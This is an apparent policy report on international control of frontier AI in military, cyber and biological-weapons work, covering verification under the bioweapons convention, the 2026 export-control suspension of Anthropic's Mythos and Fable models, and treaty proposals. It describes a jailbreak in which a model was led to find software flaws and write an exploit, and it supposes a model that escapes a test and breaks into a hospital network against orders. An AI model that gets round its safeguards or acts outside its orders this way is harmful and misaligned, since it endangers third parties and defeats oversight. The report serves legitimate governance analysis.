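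Secrecy was at least part of the reason for the refusal, but it is unclear how much the secret projects had to do with it. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason. Clarke, asked at the Pentagon whether this was so, said "Absolutely not", but then named the exposure of American biodefence capabilities as one of the government's concerns, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. Mahley had raised the same concern in July. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that her administration would have embraced the protocol, although all three secret projects had begun under President Clinton.

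Mahley's argument about numbers is weaker against a scheme for licensing frontier models, because training one takes a very large data centre, and there are far fewer of those than biology laboratories. The argument is somewhat stronger for specialised biological design tools, which can be much smaller. His argument about secrets applies just as well to AI, because a ministry that explained why it needed a particular model might reveal which diseases its vaccines could not stop.

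### Could AI do the verifying?

The United States showed little interest in verification for the next two decades. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel saw a political opening but doubted that AI could solve the underlying problem. The same equipment can make medicines or weapons, so an observer cannot immediately tell which a laboratory is working on, and some specialists now think true verification is impossible. AI could still help with smaller jobs, such as searching public information for hints of a hidden programme.

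The administration published no plan, but it held an event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is and how it could help against biological weapons. The Trench reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how AI could be made ready for verification, nobody on the panel gave a substantive answer.

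The formal talks have also been slow. A working group on strengthening the convention failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting that followed. In August 2026 the group made progress on a proposed body to review new science but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to agree on a report that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the subjects under discussion included a path towards stronger compliance and verification. Any recommendations would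 go to a review conference in 2027, so even a successful session would not produce inspectors soon.

A separate treaty on AI and biological weapons looks even less likely. Lewis argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that the main powers would first have to agree on how serious the danger is, and that China seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development.

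### What does AI add to the danger?

General models can explain a scientific paper, suggest why an experiment failed and plan the next one, which matters most to people who lack training. Biological design tools propose new molecules or genetic sequences, and are most useful to people who already know what to do with them, such as the specialists a defence ministry employs.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) concludes that new actors can increasingly obtain capabilities that once required a state programme. It attributes this to AI's help with both knowledge and design, cheaper DNA synthesis and more automated laboratories. Lewis notes that American researchers have already used AI to design new, working viruses, although these attack only bacteria.

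Developers have also begun to report misuse. In September 2026, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Anthropic described incidents that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and Google reported one user who had tried to produce a guide to making such a weapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, the user was explicitly researching attenuation, the weakening of a pathogen, which vaccine makers often do. Anthropic's filters let the model answer because the work could have been innocent.

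These reports show that people try to misuse the models and that the filters sometimes fail, but not how much further the users got than they would have with a search engine and a textbook. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar people the same tasks, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. For the ministry's application, the trial should use trained scientists with a good laboratory, because researchers would learn little from beginners about what the model adds to a state programme.

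Lewis doubts that better designs would change much. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. This is a good reason to think most governments would not want to use one. It is less reassuring about accidents and theft, because someone who does not care who dies may still want a pathogen that has no military use.

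### Who should get access?

If the same request can come from a vaccine maker or a weapons maker, a developer has to look at who is asking. According to NTI, Anthropic tried to judge intent in its September cases by combining technical evidence, such as whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with evidence about the user. The evidence about the user included the country, the credibility of the institution, the maturity of the research and any attempt to hide an identity or location.

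The same criteria could be used to vet researchers before they get a less restricted model, and would probably work well for a university hospital but less well for a government. The CIA and the Pentagon would have passed any check on institutional credibility in 2001, and so would a Soviet institute with a respectable name. A defence laboratory may also have sound reasons to hide its work, though such secrecy would count against an ordinary applicant.

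The developer or reviewer would therefore learn more from the requested tasks than from the applicant's credentials. Either could let the ministry use the model for vaccines and detectors, keep records of what the ministry asked, and require a separate request before the model helped to make any pathogen more harmful. These conditions would be much easier to enforce if the model stayed on computers that someone outside the laboratory could monitor, because once the ministry has the weights, it can remove the restrictions and the records.

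### Should the rule be stricter than for cyber?

The most dangerous biological work should be treated differently from cyber work, mainly because protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than fixing software. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers in a day, although some owners are slow to install it, which left British hospitals exposed to the WannaCry attack. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast, and health services then had to vaccinate people individually.

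This changes what a reviewer should ask for in return for permission. A cyber command that finds a flaw can report it to the manufacturer, and everyone becomes safer once the patch is out. A ministry that discovers a way around a vaccine has no equally easy remedy. Publishing the discovery may help attackers long before anyone has a better vaccine, but keeping it secret leaves other countries unable to prepare.

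Harmful software can also copy itself around the world, but engineers can disconnect machines and restore files from backups, whereas nobody can recall a contagious disease or restore the people it kills. This argument is weaker for diseases that rarely spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

The size of the possible loss changes the probabilities at which the government and the reviewer disagree. In the earlier example, the possible worldwide loss was $2 trillion, and they disagreed when its probability was between 0.5 and 5 percent. If the loss were instead a pandemic costing $20 trillion, and nothing else changed, they would disagree between 0.05 and 0.5 percent. Above 0.5 percent, the government should refuse the model in its own interest. No existing test can tell a risk of 0.05 percent from one of 0.5 percent, so the outcome would depend largely on whether the ministry had to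 show that the work was safe or the reviewer had to show that it was dangerous.

There is a legal reason to put that burden on the ministry. A state can have lawful grounds for breaking into an adversary's network, so it may lose a legitimate military advantage if it is refused a cyber model. It has no lawful offensive use for a pathogen, so if it is refused a biology model, it loses only the protective and medical benefits.

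Those benefits can be very large, however, and they cross borders. A reviewer who counts foreign deaths from a leak should also count the foreign lives that a new vaccine would save, and might have more reason than the home state to approve a medical model. There are also more chances to stop a biological attack after the model has produced a design, because the attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and a way to release the result, while a software exploit needs only a computer. But these obstacles mostly hinder amateurs, because a state laboratory already has the equipment and staff.

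A sensible rule would therefore readily allow work on vaccines, treatments and detectors, and strictly limit work that creates contagious pathogens or makes them more dangerous. The ministry should need both keys for each project of the second kind, much as scientists already need international approval for research with live smallpox virus. It should also have to meet at least Parker's standard and produce validated evidence that somebody else has made the pathogen it wants to study.

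Project Jefferson might have passed, since the Russian scientists had published their experiment and anthrax is not very contagious. But to get the second key, the Pentagon would have had to tell foreign reviewers that it was unsure of its soldiers' vaccine, the kind of disclosure Washington had refused to accept in July 2001.

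## Who decided access to the Mythos models in 2026?

Anthropic at first decided who could use the Mythos models, and from 12 June 2026 the US government did. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, came closest to being an outside reviewer. It began testing Mythos about three months after Anthropic offered it access, and it has no power to stop anyone else from using the model.

### The company's own list

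In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of more than forty organisations including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. According to Techzine, members could use it only for defence. The White House reportedly objected to wider distribution. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, including NATO. In the spring, a private company therefore decided which organisations got a head start on fixing their software, and those it left out had no obvious way to appeal.

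Anthropic had also tried to control what the American military did with its models. It refused to drop two limits from its contract with the Pentagon, one on lethal autonomous weapons and the other on mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts, and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

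The courts had not settled this dispute by November. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges split two to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its main argument is that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

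Anthropic did better in a parallel case under a different statute. A trial court granted it summary judgment on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting conditions on how it used a model, and the objection had little to do with how dangerous the model was. But a defense ministry that rejects such limits from an American company seems unlikely to accept similar ones from foreign officials.

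### The order of 2 June

The executive order of 2 June gave the government a role in early access, at least on paper. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and threshold. The NSA's director uses these to decide which models are "covered".

Under the order published in the Federal Register, the government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that the government considers its model dangerous without learning how the model scored. The order does not mention sharing the results with foreign reviewers. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, since it was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations by June. Its staff probably understand these skills better than almost anyone, but the NSA is not an ideal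 judge of who else should have a model it wants to use itself.

The order's voluntary framework gives the government 30 days of early access and lets a developer choose its other trusted partners together with the government. In April, Anthropic had drawn up its Mythos list itself.

Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured the order's rejection of mandatory licensing because he associates licensing with regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules in their own favour.

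The denial means only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a licence. It does not restrict what officials may do under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing power to license exports.

### The memorandum of 5 June

President Trump then signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The agencies have 120 days to revise how they buy AI, so that soldiers and analysts no longer work with weaker models than the public can use.

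The memorandum is also meant to stop suppliers from switching models off. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

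The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum is worded more broadly. It says that "no entity, commercial or otherwise" may disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval.

The difference in wording would matter to an international body. Suppose the body had approved the cyber command's model, and six months later learned that the model had broken into a hospital's network against its orders. The body would want to withdraw its approval, but under the fact sheet's wording it could not disable the model unless Washington, the home state, agreed.

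The memorandum's own text is less restrictive toward an international body, which is not a commercial entity and presumably not an adversary. But the body would probably have to act through the developer, which is a commercial entity, and the developer's contract would forbid it to switch the model off. If the command held the weights on its own computers, the developer could not switch the model off even if the contract allowed it.

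A treaty could instead require the home state to shut the model down. That would be consistent with the memorandum because the government would be disabling its own system, and a later president could rewrite the memorandum anyway. But it would leave enforcement to the government that wants to keep the model. The body might have more success refusing to approve the next version. The clause against disabling systems does not mention upgrades, and models improved so quickly in 2026 that an old one would probably lose much of its military value within a year or two.

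There is a good military argument for the clause. Troops who rely on a system in battle could die if somebody far away turned it off, and neither a company nor an international body would know what depended on it at that moment. But a reviewer would have the most reason to withdraw approval while an operation was going wrong.

Two former officials were fairly sympathetic to the memorandum overall. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the government depends on technology it neither built nor owns, and he wants Congress to help set the limits on its use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties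 group, was harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing members. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

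On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it inside the United States. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this was the first known time the United States had used export controls in this way.

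The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the older preview version. But ENISA lost the access that Anthropic had promised it.

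The official gave Axios two reasons for the letter. Another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. The official also wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the company, the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. The jailbreak of Fable essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws.

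A later post, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), identifies the other company as Amazon, whose researchers had written a report on the technique. Less favourably for Anthropic, it also reports that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

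Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from making the jailbreak look trivial. If its results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. The government could still justify a short pause on the grounds that one narrow jailbreak may lead to worse ones, and that nobody could have known on the first afternoon how far this one went.

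A jailbreak does not explain why the order depended on nationality, because it works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Perhaps export control was the quickest legal tool available. The order did produce the pause that Anthropic had refused a few days earlier.

### What did it take to get the models back?

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

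On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it lifted the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the new letter as saying that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. It is hard to tell how much it would have offered without the shutdown.

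According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. This test is broader than whether the safeguards worked. A foreign reviewer could have independently assessed the new classifier, but it could hardly certify that a model served American interests and would have no reason to want to.

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. An international body would need a scale like this to revoke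 an approval in a way developers thought fair, and it would be better if developers were not the only ones writing it.

### Europe waits for access

European officials had been asking for access to Mythos since the spring. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote in May to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. At the end of the month the company offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

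The two sides still had to agree on terms. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was a framework for secure access on the European side. The export order arrived less than two weeks later.

After 30 June, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about other domestic and international members of Glasswing. A European agency's access therefore seems to have depended partly on Anthropic's talks with the US government, even after the formal ban ended.

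On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). That was about 100 days after the offer, and the export order had been in force for only 18 of those days. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports months of negotiation over the nature and scope of the access. The order was an obstacle, but the public evidence does not show how much of the remaining delay came from Anthropic, Europe's own security arrangements or informal American pressure.

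OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The agency had already received an earlier OpenAI cyber model (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). American developers can evidently give a European agency a powerful model quickly when they want to and their government does not object.

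When the Commission last confirmed ENISA's access, in September, the agency had Mythos 5 for defensive use only and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that the British institute that had tested the original Mythos did not have 5.1 either. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are switched on in ENISA's copy, so outsiders cannot tell which risk the agency's tests measure.

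### Could Europe have demanded access?

The EU could not have compelled access to Mythos in June, but it probably could now. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos under an agreement with the company. The European AI Office is the regulator, and since 2 August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Agence Europe reported Virkkunen as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory from that date. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Regnier had promised in the spring that the Commission would use these powers to get Mythos if it needed to.

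The European Commission has not said whether the new powers helped produce the September agreement. If they did, a reviewer with legal powers can get results before using them. But the AI Office had only 36 people on its enforcement team when it started, according to The Next Web. That is very few for examining several frontier models at once. The Commission expects a new EU capacity for evaluating models to be working in 2027.

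The AI Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. This power is the closest thing to international control over access in the Mythos case, although it covers only one region. It would not stop an American agency from running the model on American computers, and the act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes.

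The American order ended about a month before Europe's new powers took effect. If Lutnick had sent the same letter in August, European law might have required access that American law forbade. Anthropic would probably have obeyed the US government, which has direct power over its staff and computers, and paid any fine the EU imposed. A two-key agreement would have to settle such conflicts in advance, for example by exempting the reviewers' own testing from national export controls.

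### Is this licensing?

For 18 days the United States had a licensing system, at least for two models, because the letter of 12 June explicitly said that exporting them required a licence. Whether the country has had one since then is less clear, but the Center for American Progress thinks it has.

After June, developers are probably more reluctant to refuse an official's request. Anthropic declined a request to pause, and within days it had lost the use of its two best models. Other developers have presumably noticed, and the next official who asks for a delay may get one without sending a letter. However, the government lifted the controls fairly quickly, and the executive order still doesn't require developers to ask permission. An official told Axios that the president did not want to hurt the industry.

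The critics' better argument is about procedure. A statute could have required written reasons, a published standard and a chance to appeal. Anthropic accepts such a law in principle and wants it to apply equally to every leading developer. The government can reply that Congress had not passed such a law, and that officials could not wait for one while the model was on sale worldwide.

### One rule at home and another abroad

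The United States generally gave its own agencies access while restricting other countries. Within a week, the president ordered the fastest possible access for American military and intelligence personnel, and the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries. When access to Mythos 5 was restored, American organisations got it first.

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is an awkward exception. Axios noted that Washington was treating the company as too dangerous for the government to use and its models as too dangerous for foreigners. But the Pentagon still wanted frontier AI from suppliers that would not set conditions, and it was already putting other companies' models on its classified networks.

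The government had a respectable reason for putting Americans first. It is responsible for their safety, and a few weeks' head start would let it repair its own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way in April. Some of the repairs would also benefit other countries, because when an American company fixes a flaw in a web browser, the fix protects users everywhere who install the update.

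People outside the United States would not benefit from repairs to systems that only Americans use. A European electricity company with its own software had to wait for access to the model, either directly or through an agency acting for it. The American decision showed little sign of taking this disadvantage into account, and foreign governments had no formal way to challenge the decision.

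## What do plans for international AI control say about military and classified work?

Some plans for international AI control exclude military work, while one holds armies to the same limits as companies. Each would give foreign governments some of the say over frontier AI that they lacked in the Mythos dispute. In the running example, the choice of plan could determine whether the international reviewer sees the laboratory's application.

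### Why leave military AI out?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for national regulators and certify the countries that met them, instead of judging individual models. One standard might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Others would cover the firms that train such models, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

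The idea comes partly from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but leaves penalties to its members. If the American regulator decides that a country falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. In the AI version, certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Penalties would then apply by default, so countries would need political will to waive them, rather than to impose them as is usual.

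The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting there. First, private companies were doing most of the leading research, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, civilian rules looked achievable because governments were already discussing them and could copy institutions from aviation and shipping. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues did not want civilian regulation to wait for it.

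They did not think military AI was safer, and warned that armies can compete more fiercely than firms and may take greater risks, especially when behind. They wanted talks on military AI to proceed in parallel, and hoped negotiators could later reuse the monitoring methods developed for companies.

The Biological Weapons Convention supports Trager and colleagues' view of arms control, since it still has no inspectors after half a century. Their point about private companies holds up less well. Companies still lead AI development, so spy agencies now use commercial models. Under the plan's definition, Mythos Preview is civilian because Anthropic built it, even though the NSA has reportedly used it offensively. Any version adapted inside the NSA is harder to classify. Elsewhere, Trager and colleagues base the distinction between civilian and military AI on how the technology is used. By that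 test, the NSA's use is military regardless of who built the model.

A government could exploit this ambiguity. If the cyber command directed the laboratory to train the model for it, the model would probably count as state-built and fall outside the plan. If the command bought a finished commercial model, that model would need a licence from the national regulator under international standards. The international organisation could not refuse the model itself, only decide that the regulator was failing and withdraw the whole country's certification.

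Decertifying the United States over one model would be a very blunt penalty. Trager and colleagues concede that losing a major market could weaken the trade rules for everyone, so other countries would hesitate to do it. An import ban would also do little about a model that the command kept for itself.

### What if the government is one of the developers?

The first part of Belfield's plan is also domestic regulation. Companies would notify their government before the largest training runs, initially those above about 10²⁶ operations, and might later need its approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise these national rules and check that countries followed them. It would also monitor firms and data centres directly and might eventually inspect them, so it would be closer to an international key than a body that only certifies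 countries would be.

Belfield takes the agency's two main tasks, promoting a technology and guarding against its dangers, from the IAEA's founding statute. That statute requires the IAEA to try to ensure that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". Belfield's AI agency would instead try to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". The cyber command's model would clearly have a military purpose, but the laboratory could argue that it was safe and secure if the weights were well guarded and the model stayed within its orders.

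The domestic part of the plan is meant to reassure a government that companies are not carrying out unsafe or secret training runs. It fits state projects poorly, because a government whose defence ministry trained a model would be checking its own work. The international agency, by contrast, is meant to reassure countries about one another, and they would probably most want it to check a rival's military data centre.

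The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, could affect militaries even if the agency never visited their sites. Only countries that complied with the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips, and military models need the same chips as commercial ones. Losing access to these chips would be a serious threat to most governments, but much less so to the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Other countries would have to persuade Taiwan to stop supplying the United States, its most important protector, to deprive the American military of chips.

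In the last part of the plan, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities. Belfield argues that this joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than separate projects run by large companies or single states. It would also make the American government a developer as well as the holder of the national key. America's allies could object to a dangerous model, but they might want the same military advantage. Agreements with adversaries come only in the project's final phase, so until then the countries most worried about its models would be excluded.

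### A limit that binds armies too

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest of the three plans on state projects. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, which they think could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its initial Executive Council, with a technical body under them.

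The draft bans all new training above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Belfield's figure, twenty times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models could keep running but could receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

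Under Article IV, each government promises not to conduct banned training or permit anyone else in its jurisdiction to conduct it. There is no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. The cyber command's new frontier model would therefore be illegal whatever its score on the reviewer's cyber test. The head of the technical body could allow larger runs for activities considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but China could veto an exception for an American hacking model.

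A smaller military model could still be legal, but getting permission would be difficult. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the training run in writing. The developer would show the technical body its training code and data, under protections against copying, and hand over versions of the model on request. The technical body would have to share all the information it received with both governments, although a separate article bars governments from obtaining models they did not train unless the owner permits it. An American agency building a hacking tool would therefore have to tell China a good deal about it, and a Chinese agency would have to do the same for the United States, so few such applications seem likely.

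The draft is much less strict about what armies do with models they already have. The cyber command could keep using any model trained before the agreement took effect. A specialised biological design tool might need fewer than 10²² operations, in which case the defence ministry from the earlier example could train it without asking anyone. The limits are meant to prevent superintelligence and are a poor test of whether a small model could help design a pathogen.

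Scher and colleagues suggest one rule about cyber operations while illustrating how countries might work up to the full agreement. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including power grids and hospitals. The cyber command could then keep its model but could not use it to attack those targets first.

### How would inspectors treat secret sites?

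The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require military data centres to be declared like any others. It covers every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, so Article VII allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. If the technical body could not establish that the chips at a site were doing only permitted work, the chips would have to be switched off. They admit that other members might consider this special treatment unfair.

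The lighter inspections would help an agency that only wanted to run existing models. For an agency that wanted to train a new one, they seem to conflict with Article IV, which would require foreign inspectors to be physically present to approve the training run. Negotiators would have to decide which rule applied at a classified site.

Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. While the council had only its two initial members, either could block an inspection of its own military base, a power smaller countries would not have.

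Even a prompt inspection could come too late to stop a run. By the draft's estimates, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in just under three hours. But a site that large would be hard to hide, and one with 1,000 chips would need almost 12 days.

Another problem is that the monitoring might include equipment that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. President Trump's June memorandum would probably not allow a council that included China to have that power over American military chips.

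### What could each side do after a refusal?

If Chinese inspectors refused to approve an American military model, Washington could complain under the draft's dispute procedure. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that the case would go to the Executive Council, where China could block a decision in Washington's favour, and there is no independent court or panel.

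If the United States trained the model anyway, it could use the same consensus requirement to block a formal finding against itself. The draft therefore also lets countries act on their own. It treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, even if they only wanted a better hacking tool. On credible evidence, another member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging the project with a cyberattack or bombing the data centre. That member would normally try measures such as sanctions first, and the council would review the Protective Actions afterwards. Enforcement might therefore depend on units much like the cyber command.

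Scher and colleagues argue that making the threat of attack explicit would deter cheating and that written conditions would limit its abuse. But a nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just been bombed might not accept that the attack was lawful, even though it had agreed not to retaliate. The threat is more believable against a small country than against either of the two countries that would run the agreement.

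A government that felt it needed a new military model could leave the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose with 12 months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it complied, it would lose the means to train that model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also accept that no government is ready to sign their draft.

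### What have governments actually agreed?

Governments have agreed to much less, and they have discussed military AI separately from frontier models. In February 2026 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss the responsible military use of AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe the United States and China as increasingly detached from that process, at least for now. In June UN members held the first discussion of military AI under UN auspices, a three-day meeting in Geneva that was officially an "informal exchange", according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

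In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a bilateral dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents, and in November they issued a statement on human control of military AI. The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. But it would operate after something had gone wrong, and it gives neither government a say in which models the other trains.

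The November statement deals more directly with security uses, as did a 2024 agreement between the two countries on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The principle of human control concerns who makes the decision when an army uses AI. The cyber command could probably satisfy it by having an officer approve each operation, and still use the model that an international reviewer had refused.

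The White House accord of 29 September is an agreement with companies, which President Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

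The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise covers accidents like those of the summer, but it would not restrict the cyber command, which intends its model to break into networks. A well-built hacking model would also pass the audits, which are supposed to check whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

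None of these arrangements requires a government to ask anyone's permission for a military model. The table compares them with the three plans.

| Design | Covers state projects? | Who decides? | Remedy if a state refuses to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian certification (Trager and colleagues) | No, if the state builds the model for military or intelligence work | National regulators license models; an international body certifies countries | Loss of certification and restrictions on trade in AI products and chips |
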